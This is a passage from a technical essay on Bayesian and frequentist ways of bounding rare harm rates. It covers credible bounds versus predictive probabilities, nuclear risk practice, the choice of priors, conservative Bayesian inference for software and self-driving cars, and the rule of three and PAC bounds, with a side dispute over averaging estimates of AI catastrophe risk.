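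Suppose the posterior puts 96% of its weight on a harm rate of $10^{-9}$ and 4% on a rate of $10^{-3}$. The 95% credible bound is then $10^{-9}$, a thousand times below the limit. The predictive probability is

$$0.96 \times 10^{-9} + 0.04 \times 10^{-3} \approx 4 \times 10^{-5},$$

which is forty times above it. The bad hypothesis fits inside the 5% that the credible bound leaves out, yet it supplies practically all the risk. People often assume that a 95th percentile is more cautious than a mean, but here the mean is 40,000 times higher.

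The reverse happens when 90% of the weight is on $10^{-9}$ and 10% is on $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The predictive probability is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the limit. The 95% credible bound is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, five times the limit, because the worse hypothesis has 10% of the weight and the bound can leave out at most 5%.

A predictive probability limits how high the credible bound can be. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative exceeds 20 times its mean with a probability of at most 5%. So if the predictive probability is $10^{-6}$, the 95% credible bound is at most $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A 95% credible bound limits the predictive probability much less tightly, because the remaining 5% of the weight could lie on hypotheses under which harm is certain. The predictive probability would then be at least 5%. For a credible bound alone to guarantee a predictive probability of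 at most $10^{-6}$, its credible level would have to be above 99.9999%.

### Probability of frequency

Nuclear engineers faced the same ambiguity. To resolve it, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* to use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. This distinction is close to Lewis's distinction between chance and credence.

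Kaplan and Garrick used a coin to illustrate the difference between a probability and a frequency. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The fraction of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is uncertain, so they described it with a curve that shows how probable each fraction is, a format they called *probability of frequency*. The mean of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but the mean alone does not determine the curve.

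They needed the format because whenever they presented a risk curve, someone would ask how confident they were in it. A risk curve shows how likely an accident is to cause at least a given amount of damage. If the curve already expresses the analysts' confidence, the question amounts to asking how confident they are in their confidence. It was still a reasonable question. An official review group had criticized the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, mainly over uncertainty about its risk curves.

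Kaplan and Garrick imagined running the same plant for millions of years and recording how often each kind of accident happens. The record would contain definite frequencies. Since nobody has run the experiment, those frequencies are unknown, and analysts can assign probabilities to their possible values. They then draw a family of curves instead of a single one. For each level of damage, the 90th percentile curve shows a frequency that the analysts are 90% confident the true frequency does not exceed, so each point on the curve is a credible bound.

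Analysts can still reduce the family of curves to a single number, such as an expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick warned that this discards a lot of information. They suggested comparing two designs by looking at both families of curves side by side and asking whether the safer design is worth its extra cost. Kaplan (1993), in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, returned to the same concepts when discussing what happens in a plant after its core has melted.

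American nuclear regulation uses both means and percentiles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates randomness from lack of knowledge in its guidance on uncertainty. A plant's risk model is made up of diagrams of accident sequences, which represent randomness, such as which pump fails and when. Lack of knowledge about the inputs, such as the pump's true failure rate, gives the model's result a distribution.

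Analysts first compare the mean of that distribution with the regulator's acceptance guideline. They may also use means to drop a hazard whose mean frequency is at least a hundred times lower than that of another hazard with equal or worse consequences, after allowing for the uncertainty in both. When they want an upper limit, they use a percentile. The NRC notes that a "bounding" value may correspond to the 95th or 98th percentile of a best estimate, and it leaves decision makers to judge whether a given percentile is high enough to count as bounding.

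The commission's independent advisers pressed for both kinds of figure while it was drafting its safety goals in the 1980s. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), they wanted more attention to a *mean* frequency of core melts, with a target of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A year later they asked for best estimates with a full display of the uncertainties. They admitted that how to use such uncertain information in a specific decision "remains to be determined".

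### Why one decision needs only the mean

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, imagined a "definitive number" that, if you knew it, you would adopt as the probability of an event. For the grid, this number is the harm rate. He showed that if you have to state a probability for a single occurrence without learning anything more, consistency requires the mean of your distribution for the definitive number, rather than the median, which some people had suggested.

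The argument from expected loss is short. Let $L$ be the loss if harm occurs. Under hypothesis $T$ the expected loss is $r_T L$, and averaging over the hypotheses gives

$$\sum_T P(T \mid D)\, r_T\, L = L \times P(H \mid D).$$

The harm rates affect the result only through their mean. Any two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice, however much their shapes differ.

Suppose a blackout would cost £1 billion and a controller would save £100,000 a year in fuel. With the posterior of 96% on $10^{-9}$ and 4% on $10^{-3}$, the expected loss is about £40,000 a year, so the utility expects to gain £60,000 a year by installing the controller. It would expect the same gain if the engineers knew for certain that the harm rate was $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The median and the 95% credible bound are both $10^{-9}$, so a utility that used either would put the expected loss at £1 a year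 and would install the controller even if it saved only £2 a year in fuel.

This is a strong argument against basing a decision on a credible bound alone. But it assumes that the utility decides once, can't learn more first, and cares only about its expected loss. Many safety decisions violate at least one of these assumptions.

### When every copy shares the unknown rate

Suppose the utility installs the controller on 10,000 networks, and the same hypothesis holds for all of them. Assume also that, given the harm rate, blackouts on different networks are independent. The table compares a fleet whose rate is known to be $4 \times 10^{-5}$ with one whose rate is either $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-3}$, as before.

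| In one year, across 10,000 networks | Rate known to be $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 96% on $10^{-9}$, 4% on $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of blackouts | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of at least one | 33% | 4% |
| Probability of five or more | 0.006% | 3.9% |

The expected number of blackouts is the same, but with the uncertain rate there will almost certainly be none if the good hypothesis is true and about ten if the bad one is. The same would happen if one controller ran for 10,000 years at an unchanging rate.

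If each blackout costs the same, the utility's expected loss is equal in the two cases. But ten blackouts in a year could cost far more than ten times as much as one, since repair crews and spare transformers would run out, and the uncertain fleet would then be worse. The uncertain fleet is better if a single blackout would end the whole programme, because its chance of having any is only 4%. The predictive probability for one network is the same for both fleets, so it can't be used to tell which is worse.

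Howard worked out what else is needed. For $n$ trials that are alike as far as anyone can tell, the probability of a given number of occurrences depends on the first $n$ moments of the distribution, that is, on the averages of $R$, $R^2$ and so on up to $R^n$. With two networks, the probability that both black out is $E[R^2]$. If one has already done so, the probability for the other becomes

$$\frac{E[R^2]}{E[R]} \approx \frac{0.04 \times 10^{-6}}{4 \times 10^{-5}} = 10^{-3}.$$

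One blackout thus multiplies the predictive probability for every other network by 25. Howard's own example was a group of nuclear plants with a low probability of failure, where one failure significantly raises the probability that analysts must assign to a second. He pointed out that even seeing a coin land heads should make you expect heads a little more, unless you are certain that the coin is fair.

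Shared rates also matter inside a single system. Suppose a plant floods only if two identical valves both fail, and the valves have the same unknown failure rate. Squaring the mean rate gives $(E[R])^2$, which is lower than the correct figure, $E[R^2]$. With the 96% and 4% weights, it is again too low by a factor of 25. Nuclear analysts call this effect the *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and the NRC says they should assess it. So calculating even the predictive probability for the whole system may require full distributions for its parts.

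### Finding out the rate first

A utility that can wait may want to investigate before it installs anything. Suppose a study could reveal the harm rate of the controller that saves £100,000 a year. With 96% probability the rate would turn out to be $10^{-9}$, and the utility would install the controller and gain nearly the full £100,000. With 4% probability it would be $10^{-3}$, which implies an expected loss of £1 million a year, and the utility would not install it. The expected gain is about £96,000 with the study and £60,000 without it, so the study is worth up to £36,000 for the first year alone.

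If the engineers already knew that the rate was $4 \times 10^{-5}$, the study would be worth nothing, although the predictive probability would be the same. Howard also proved that knowing in advance whether the event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing its definitive number. Here, knowing in advance whether there will be a blackout would be worth about £40,000.

### Limits that protect individuals

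An average can also hide that some people face much more risk than others. The NRC adopted separate safety goals for individuals and society. Under the individual goal, nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health because of a nuclear plant. The numerical objective for this goal is that an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of sudden death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The goal for society compares nuclear power with competing ways to generate electricity.

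Suppose the utility's 10,000 networks really differ, and 4% of them have a harm rate of $10^{-3}$. The average rate is still $4 \times 10^{-5}$, but 400 communities live with 25 times that rate. Kaplan and Garrick used a separate "population variability curve" for differences like this between plants. A limit that protects individuals has to hold for each community, so a low average does not satisfy it. A 95% bound across the networks would not reveal the problem either, because those 400 networks make up less than 5% of the total.

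If all the networks instead share one unknown rate, every community faces the same predictive probability. But if the regulator has promised that the harm rate is below $10^{-6}$, there is a 4% chance that she has broken the promise to everyone. The credible statement gives the probability that she has kept it, 96%, while the predictive probability is the risk a resident faces, so neither can replace the other.

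### A dispute about means

A dispute about the risk of catastrophe from AI shows how much can depend on the way one summarizes a distribution. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran a contest with prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk. The fund's central estimate of the probability that AI, once invented, would cause a catastrophe was 15%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay entered in the contest, gave a headline figure of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI.

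The author, a health economist, started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold. For instance, it must be harder to build AI systems that share human aims than ones that don't, and a misbehaving system must gain enough power to overcome humanity. The author asked 42 people for the probability of each condition, given the ones before it. A computer then picked one answer at random for each condition, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

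Multiplying the average answers would have given 18.7%. Most of the simulated results were much lower, because a single low answer makes the product low however high the others are. About half were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The author concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

To reduce the 5,000 results to one figure, the author took the geometric mean of their odds. If the results are $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the summary $p_g$ satisfies

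$$\frac{p_g}{1 - p_g} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} \right)^{1/n}.$$

A geometric mean gives very low values much more influence than an arithmetic mean does. For the posterior that puts 96% on $10^{-9}$ and 4% on $10^{-3}$, the weighted geometric mean is about $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$, while the predictive probability is $4 \times 10^{-5}$.

Several readers objected that the Future Fund had asked for fair betting odds, which follow the arithmetic mean, 9.65% in the essay's simulations. For example, if a game is equally likely to give you a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, your overall chance is 25%. If the game pays \$80 when you win and costs \$20 when you lose, you should expect to gain \$5 per game. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%. Using that figure, you would expect to lose \$11 per game and would turn down a good bet. Another reader noticed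 that the essay gave a 7.6% chance to worlds with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining several people's estimates of the same probability. One of the critics accepted it for that purpose and recommended pooling the experts' estimates of each input geometrically, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. The author thought the survey results might still be enough like forecasts to justify a geometric mean, but agreed that the arithmetic mean was clearly right for coins and bets. However, the essay presents its 5,000 results as worlds we might live in and gives a probability for each group of them. On that interpretation, the critics are right, and the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean.

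The author only weakly preferred the geometric mean and thought the argument about averages missed the point. As an illustration, the author noted that a shop would sell no trousers if it stocked them for the average number of human legs, slightly less than two. The author also described a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year, whose owner learns from a builder that the chance is 50% for houses wired by a certain bad electrician and 1% for others. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because a house wired by that electrician should be sold or rewired, while any other needs hardly any precautions. This is a good argument for investigating, and the author accordingly recommended spending much more on finding out whether AI poses a high or a low risk. But an owner who must buy insurance before finding out should still use the 10% figure.

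According to the essay, its method is fragile if the answers to different steps are correlated, because the computer draws each one independently. A further objection is that an average doesn't show how widely the risks vary, and this applies to any distribution of risks, including a posterior over harm rates. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from one of several urns. The urns could be split evenly between risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or between 1% and 19%. Or nine tenths of them could have a risk of 0.1% and one tenth a risk of 99.1%. The predictive probability is 10% in all three cases, but the 95% credible bound is 10.1%, 19% and 99.1% respectively.

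Someone can look at real urns to see which arrangement is correct, but a modeller can choose between arrangements. She could let hypotheses about the grid differ in whether next summer will be hot, or she could treat a hot summer as a random event within each hypothesis. This choice doesn't affect next year's probability of a blackout, but it can change the credible bound a lot. Before accepting a credible bound, a regulator therefore needs to know which uncertainties the engineers treated as part of the unknown rate and which they averaged over.

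## How far the prior decides the number

Predictive probabilities and credible bounds both come from a posterior, which depends on the prior weights engineers chose before looking at the data. Bayesians often defend this choice by pointing out that people with different priors come to agree as data accumulate, but this can take a very long time when harms are rare. A controller good enough to license will probably have caused no blackouts, and a record without blackouts fits any harm rate low enough that none would be expected in that time.

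If the harm rate is $x$ per trial and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ harm-free trials is $(1-x)^n$. If each system-year is one trial, the probability of 1,000 harm-free years is 0.99999 under hypothesis A, 0.999 under B and 0.37 under C. Such a record multiplies the odds of A against C by only 2.7 and barely changes the odds of A against B from those the engineers set.

### Priors for total ignorance

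In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He treated every possible value of the unknown rate as equally likely, which is a *uniform* prior. For harm after $n$ harm-free trials, this gives

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{\int_0^1 x(1-x)^n\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dx} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

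This is the *rule of succession*. A common alternative is the *Jeffreys prior*. Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule for choosing priors that would give the same conclusions whether one works with the rate or with, say, its logarithm. For a harm rate $x$, his rule gives a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$.

Both priors belong to the *beta* family, whose densities are proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. After $n$ harm-free trials, a beta prior gives a predictive probability of $a/(a+b+n)$. The uniform prior has $a = b = 1$. The Jeffreys prior has $a = b = 0.5$, so its predictive probability is $0.5/(n+1)$.

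| Harm-free trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |

With no data, both priors make a blackout in the first year as likely as not, which no engineer believes. After a million harm-free trials they differ by a factor of two, and more harm-free trials will never close that gap, because with no harms the numerator comes entirely from the prior. Observed harms would narrow it. With $r$ harms, the numerator becomes $r + a$, so after ten harms in a million trials the two answers are only 5% apart.

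Both priors make it very unlikely that the controller's harm rate is below the regulator's limit of $10^{-6}$. The probability is one in a million under the uniform prior and about one in 1,600 under the Jeffreys prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, objects that the Jeffreys prior favours rates near zero and so violates the principle of indifference, which calls for equal weights on possibilities one can't tell apart. But a prior that is uniform over rates is not uniform over their logarithms, so the principle doesn't determine which prior to use.

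The choice of prior can change the bound by much more than a factor of two. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) considered a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. A uniform prior puts the 95% credible bound on the reaction rate at 1.8%. The bound shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ shrink together towards zero, and some statisticians also recommend this limiting prior as "noninformative".

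### The rates missing from the list

The engineers' three hypotheses are also a prior over harm rates. Suppose they start from the pessimistic end of their credal set, with weights of 0.8901 on A, 0.0999 on B and 0.01 on C. The predictive probability is then $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times the limit. After $n$ harm-free system-years it becomes

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{\sum_T p_T\, r_T\,(1-r_T)^n}{\sum_T p_T\,(1-r_T)^n},$$

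where $p_T$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $T$ and $r_T$ its harm rate. To meet the limit, C's weight has to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. This takes about 2,400 harm-free system-years, which a fleet of 10,000 controllers would accumulate in three months.

A uniform prior would need almost a million clean years. The three hypotheses need so few because none of them has a harm rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. A clean record of 2,400 years is strong evidence against a rate of $10^{-3}$, but it would happen 79% of the time if the rate were $10^{-4}$. By leaving such rates out, the engineers have assumed that a controller which isn't as bad as C must be at least as good as B. The table shows what happens if they move some weight from A to a fourth hypothesis.

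| Prior | Harm-free system-years needed to reach $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|
| A, B and C, with C at 0.0001 | None |
| A, B and C, with C at 0.01 | 2,400 |
| The same, with 0.1 moved from A to a rate of $10^{-4}$ | 25,000 |
| The same, with 0.2 moved from A to a rate of $10^{-5}$ | 97,000 |
| Jeffreys | 500,000 |
| Uniform | 1,000,000 |

Engineers who list three hypotheses for convenience could easily make this assumption without noticing.

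### The least favourable prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 for safety-critical software, is meant to avoid such accidental assumptions. The assessor states only the parts of a prior that the evidence supports. Many complete priors fit these statements, and CBI finds the one least favourable to the claim.

In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence $q$ that the harm rate $R$ is at most $e$, and says nothing else. The system then completes $n$ harm-free trials, and the claim is that $R$ is at most $p$, where $p$ is no smaller than $e$. One can construct the worst prior in three steps:

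1. Weight between $e$ and $p$ would support the claim, and the assessor has not promised any there. Move it all above $p$.
2. The weight $q$ has to stay at or below $e$. It helps the claim least if it predicts the clean record as badly as possible, so put it at $e$ itself.
3. The remaining $1-q$ hurts the claim most if it predicts the clean record as well as possible, so put it just above $p$.

Bayes' rule then gives the least posterior confidence in the claim:

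$$\frac{q(1-e)^n}{q(1-e)^n + (1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

The odds in favour of the claim are the prior odds, $q/(1-q)$, multiplied by $[(1-e)/(1-p)]^n$. If $p = e$, the second factor is 1, and confidence stays at $q$ however long the system runs without harm. This is because in the worst prior the good rate is $e$ and the bad rate is just above it, so no record can distinguish them. For a stricter claim, with $p$ below $e$, the least confidence is zero, since all of $q$ could lie between $p$ and $e$.

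Suppose the grid engineers are 90% confident that the harm rate is at most $10^{-7}$, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that it is at most $10^{-6}$. The engineers need about 830,000 harm-free system-years, compared with about three million under the usual method without a prior. If they are instead 90% confident that the rate is at most $9 \times 10^{-7}$, they need 7.5 million, and if their bound is $10^{-6}$, no number of harm-free system-years is enough.

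The worst prior depends on which quantity is being calculated. The predictive probability is highest when the bad rate is around $1/n$, which is high enough to matter but low enough to have probably escaped notice. With 90% prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-7}$, the worst predictive probability falls to $10^{-6}$ after about 44,000 harm-free system-years. An assessor who instead calculated it from the prior that is worst for the credible bound would report $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ at that point, about a fifth of the true worst case. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against this mistake, which always makes the result too optimistic.

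Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the unstated details of a prior can affect the amount of testing required. They consider software that runs only on demand, like a reactor's shutdown system. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only the weights that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: up to $10^{-6}$, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. With other targets and dividing points, it ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000, although a uniform prior would have required 4,602 every time. The uniform prior has the same three weights, so the tenfold difference comes from its shape within the ranges.

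### How many miles for a self-driving car?

The best-known applications of CBI concern autonomous vehicles. American drivers had about $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ fatal accidents per mile in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated, without a prior, that a vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how prior knowledge would change that result. They assumed that the developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower than human drivers', that every mile carries the same risk independently of the others, and that no vehicle can have a rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile.

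With 90% prior confidence that the developers had reached their target, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough, but with 10% confidence, 476 million are needed. A method based on worst-case assumptions can therefore require less driving than RAND's, because it uses prior knowledge that RAND left out.

A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the required 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. An assessor who began with 95% confidence in the target would not need to drive any miles.

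The 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues compares the miles needed for 95% confidence after some fatalities:

| Prior | 1 fatality, claim of $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$ per mile | 43 fatalities, claim of $8.72 \times 10^{-9}$ per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| CBI, 90% confidence in the target | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give nearly the same requirement after 43 fatalities, as expected. The CBI requirement is three to four times theirs after one fatality and about twelve times theirs after 43, because the assessor's partial statement still allows an unfavourable prior that is consistent with the record.

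Evidence also loses value when conditions change. Suppose a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles in one city and now moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, the vehicle needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the new city, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first city required because the assessor now has only a comparison between the cities, not 90% confidence in a target for the second one.

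*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out a similar case for a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

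### What the operating record leaves out

CBI's guarantee covers the prior but not the data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines records that count failures without describing them. Its example is a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but the log may record only that it failed.

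If there are no failures, all the assessors need the same number of correct decisions for 95% confidence, whether or not they can tell the types of failure apart. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that it occurred needs a finite amount of further clean operation to restore that confidence, but one who also knows its type may never regain it. Under the worst prior, a good monitor may make only the other type of error, in which case a single failure of the observed type rules out the monitor's being good.

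An assessor can make the requirement finite by arguing that even the best monitor makes each type of error with a probability of at least, say, $10^{-15}$. The requirement can still be a thousand times higher than for the assessor with the less detailed log. Each calculation is conservative only for the evidence it uses. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types repeat the calculation for every possible combination and take the lowest confidence.

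The same could happen with the grid. A log entry reading "one blackout" multiplies the odds of C against B by 1,000. If the entry also recorded that the controller's command had started the blackout, it would practically rule out A and B, because neither includes such a mechanism.

### Contaminating a prior

CBI grew out of *robust Bayesian analysis*, in which statisticians vary the prior to see how much the conclusions change. One standard tool is a *contamination class*. The analyst keeps a base prior $P_0$ but allows for a fraction $\eta$ of it to be wrong in any way at all:

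$$\{(1-\eta)P_0 + \eta Q : Q \text{ is any distribution of the harm rate}\}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0, the analyst has only the base prior, and if $\eta$ is 1, only a set of possible rates with no weights.

With the engineers' original weights as the base prior, including C at 0.0001, the predictive probability is $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$. With 1% contamination, the highest value in the class is about 1%, because $Q$ could make harm certain. Harm-free operation quickly rules out such extremes, and the highest value falls to about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ after 1,000 system-years and to the limit after 4,200. By then, the most damaging $Q$ puts all its weight on a rate of about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which lies in the gap in the engineers' list. With 10% contamination, the controller needs about 44,000 harm-free system-years to reach the limit.

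Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper distinguishes the purposes of the two methods. A robust analyst compares the highest and lowest answers and concludes that the choice of prior hardly matters if they are close. A conservative assessor checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable. A regulator usually needs only the second check, but she could use the first to decide whether to argue with the engineers about the prior or wait for more data.

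A contamination class still depends on someone's choice of $\eta$. The evidence required differs by a factor of ten between $\eta = 1\%$ and $\eta = 10\%$, though both values seem modest.

### When every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. If none of them is true, the posterior still adds up to 1, and with enough data it normally concentrates on the hypothesis whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Statisticians measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds that of the predicted one.

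Suppose the grid's true harm rate is $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is not on the list. The closest hypothesis is B, which has nearly all the weight after a million system-years and about 30 blackouts. The model then gives a probability of harm of $10^{-6}$, so the controller appears to meet the limit exactly when the true rate is 30 times the limit. The model understates the risk in the same way for true rates up to about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Above that, C is closer and the model overstates the risk.

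In this case the engineers could at least discover the problem by comparing the 30 blackouts with the one that B predicts. They are worse off if no blackouts occur, because they then have nothing to compare with the predictions. At a harm rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the first 10,000 system-years have a 74% probability of passing without a blackout. Those blackout-free years would eliminate C, even if it had begun with a weight of 0.01, and the predictive probability would fall to $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, about 275 times too low.

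Contamination would help here by restoring the missing rates. But every prior in the class above assumes a constant rate and independent years, which may also be false. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model an assessor who doubts independence. In one example, she is 75% confident that a system's failure probability is at most $10^{-5}$ per demand and wants to be confident that it is at most $10^{-4}$. If tests are independent, each success raises the minimum confidence she can justify. If she gives some weight to the possibility that successes tend to follow successes, that minimum rises at first and then falls as successes accumulate.

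The reason is that a very long run without failures fits two explanations. The system may be reliable, or the tests may have been unusually easy and failures will come later in clusters. Hypothesis B describes a grid of the second kind. If a fleet has operated through several mild summers in a row, its record provides less evidence about heat waves than you would expect from its total system-years.

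### Can engineering knowledge settle the prior?

Winkler and colleagues argue for basing the prior on what people already know. Radiologists had long used an older contrast agent, which caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. It would be reasonable to expect a similar rate from the new agent, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. Winkler and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to those two judgements. With that prior, after 167 patients without a reaction, the probability of a reaction in the next patient was 0.022%, and the 95% credible bound was 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

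Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious assumption can understate a risk. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A "conservative" upper bound on the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at less than 2%, but using the expected rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gave 5.3%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid about everything they know and report the whole posterior.

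This is good advice when the knowledge determines the posterior, but in the contrast agent example the two judgements don't determine it. Another prior that satisfies both puts 5% of its weight on a rate of 0.75% and the rest on 0.118%. After the same 167 patients, this prior gives the next patient a 0.13% chance of a reaction, six times the published figure. The beta distribution put most of its weight extremely close to zero, which neither judgement required, and CBI was designed to remove unstated assumptions of this kind.

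The most valuable engineering knowledge would be evidence that a system has no faults at all. If an assessor has confidence $q$ that the failure probability is exactly zero, then $e = 0$. This removes the floor that stopped confidence from rising when $p = e$, so harm-free operation raises confidence in every bound above zero. The claim is realistic for some systems, such as a nuclear protection system, which can be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Salako and Zhao use an example with 70% prior confidence that such a system is free of faults. In that case, clean tests no longer reduce confidence in the long run, even if they may be correlated, but they may not raise it very far. With a 10% prior probability of positive correlation, the least confidence in a bound of $10^{-4}$ can never exceed about 87.5%.

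Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating $q$ from history, as the fraction of similar systems, similarly verified, that turned out to have no safety faults. That brings back the reference class problem. They also admit that even a long history can't distinguish systems with no faults from systems whose faults almost never cause a failure, which is why their vehicle example uses a small positive $e$. Similar systems may also differ too much for their history to apply. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes could reduce the driving required, but that even small software changes can significantly alter a vehicle's behaviour.

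A single failure also removes all the weight this kind of prior puts on zero, because a fault-free system can't fail. The result then depends on how the assessor distributed the remaining $1-q$. If she didn't specify this, the worst-case prior can make failure almost certain, and no amount of later success will restore any confidence.

A claim of this sort is hard to support for software that relies on machine learning. Zhao and colleagues therefore base their vehicle's prior on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The grid controller could have a similar backup, and a machine-checked proof might justify high confidence that its code does what the designers specified. But under hypothesis C, commands that follow the specification can still start a cascade, because the designers misunderstood the grid. A proof about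 the code therefore gives the engineers no reason to lower C's weight.

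## Credible, confidence and PAC bounds

If a credible bound can depend so much on the prior, a regulator may ask for a bound that doesn't need one. Several methods produce such bounds, often with a figure like "95%" attached. In a credible bound, that figure is a degree of belief about one controller's harm rate, whereas in a confidence bound it is the method's success rate. If many engineers applied the method, each to fresh data, at least 95% of them would get a bound that holds.

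### The rule of three

A confidence bound treats the harm rate $x$ as a fixed unknown number and the data as random. After $n$ independent trials without harm, the engineers rule out every rate for which the probability of such a record, $(1-x)^n$, is below some small $\delta$. The highest rate left is

$$x = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the bound is $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a limit of $10^{-6}$ per year, the engineers need about three million harm-free system-years, which would take a fleet of 10,000 controllers 300 years. A single blackout would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million system-years.

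RAND's figure of 275 million miles for self-driving cars comes from the same formula. Zhao and colleagues note that a uniform prior gives a 95% credible bound at the same limit after a distance that differs by only one mile. But RAND's result means that if the fatality rate were above the limit, the probability of driving that far without a fatality would be at most 5%. Unlike the credible bound, it does not give the probability that the rate is below the limit.

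A regulator who confuses the two can end up certifying mostly unsafe designs. Suppose she tests 1,000 designs for three million system-years each. Ten of them never cause harm, and the other 990 have harm rates just above the limit of $10^{-6}$. About 49 of the bad designs will have clean records by luck, as will all ten good ones. The method performs as guaranteed, because the bound is wrong for only 49 of the 1,000 designs. But she certifies the 59 designs with clean records, so five in six of her certificates are false. A Bayesian who knew that only 1% of designs were good would give a design with a clean record a 17% chance of meeting the limit, which matches the 10 in 59 that do.

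### Choosing a controller with the same data

The rule of three also assumes that the engineers chose the controller before seeing the test results. Suppose they try 1,000 settings, each for 3,000 independent trials, and every setting has a true harm rate of 0.2%. Any one setting has only a 0.25% chance of causing no harm in its trials, but the chance that at least one setting does so is over 90%. If the engineers pick such a setting and apply the rule of three, they get a bound of 0.1%, half the true rate.

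*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) bounds, from a theory of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allow for this selection. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidates. (Learning theorists call them hypotheses, but here they are controllers, not world models.) A candidate with a harm rate above $\epsilon$ has a clean record with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n}$. The probability that *any* such candidate has one is therefore at most $|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-\epsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

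$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

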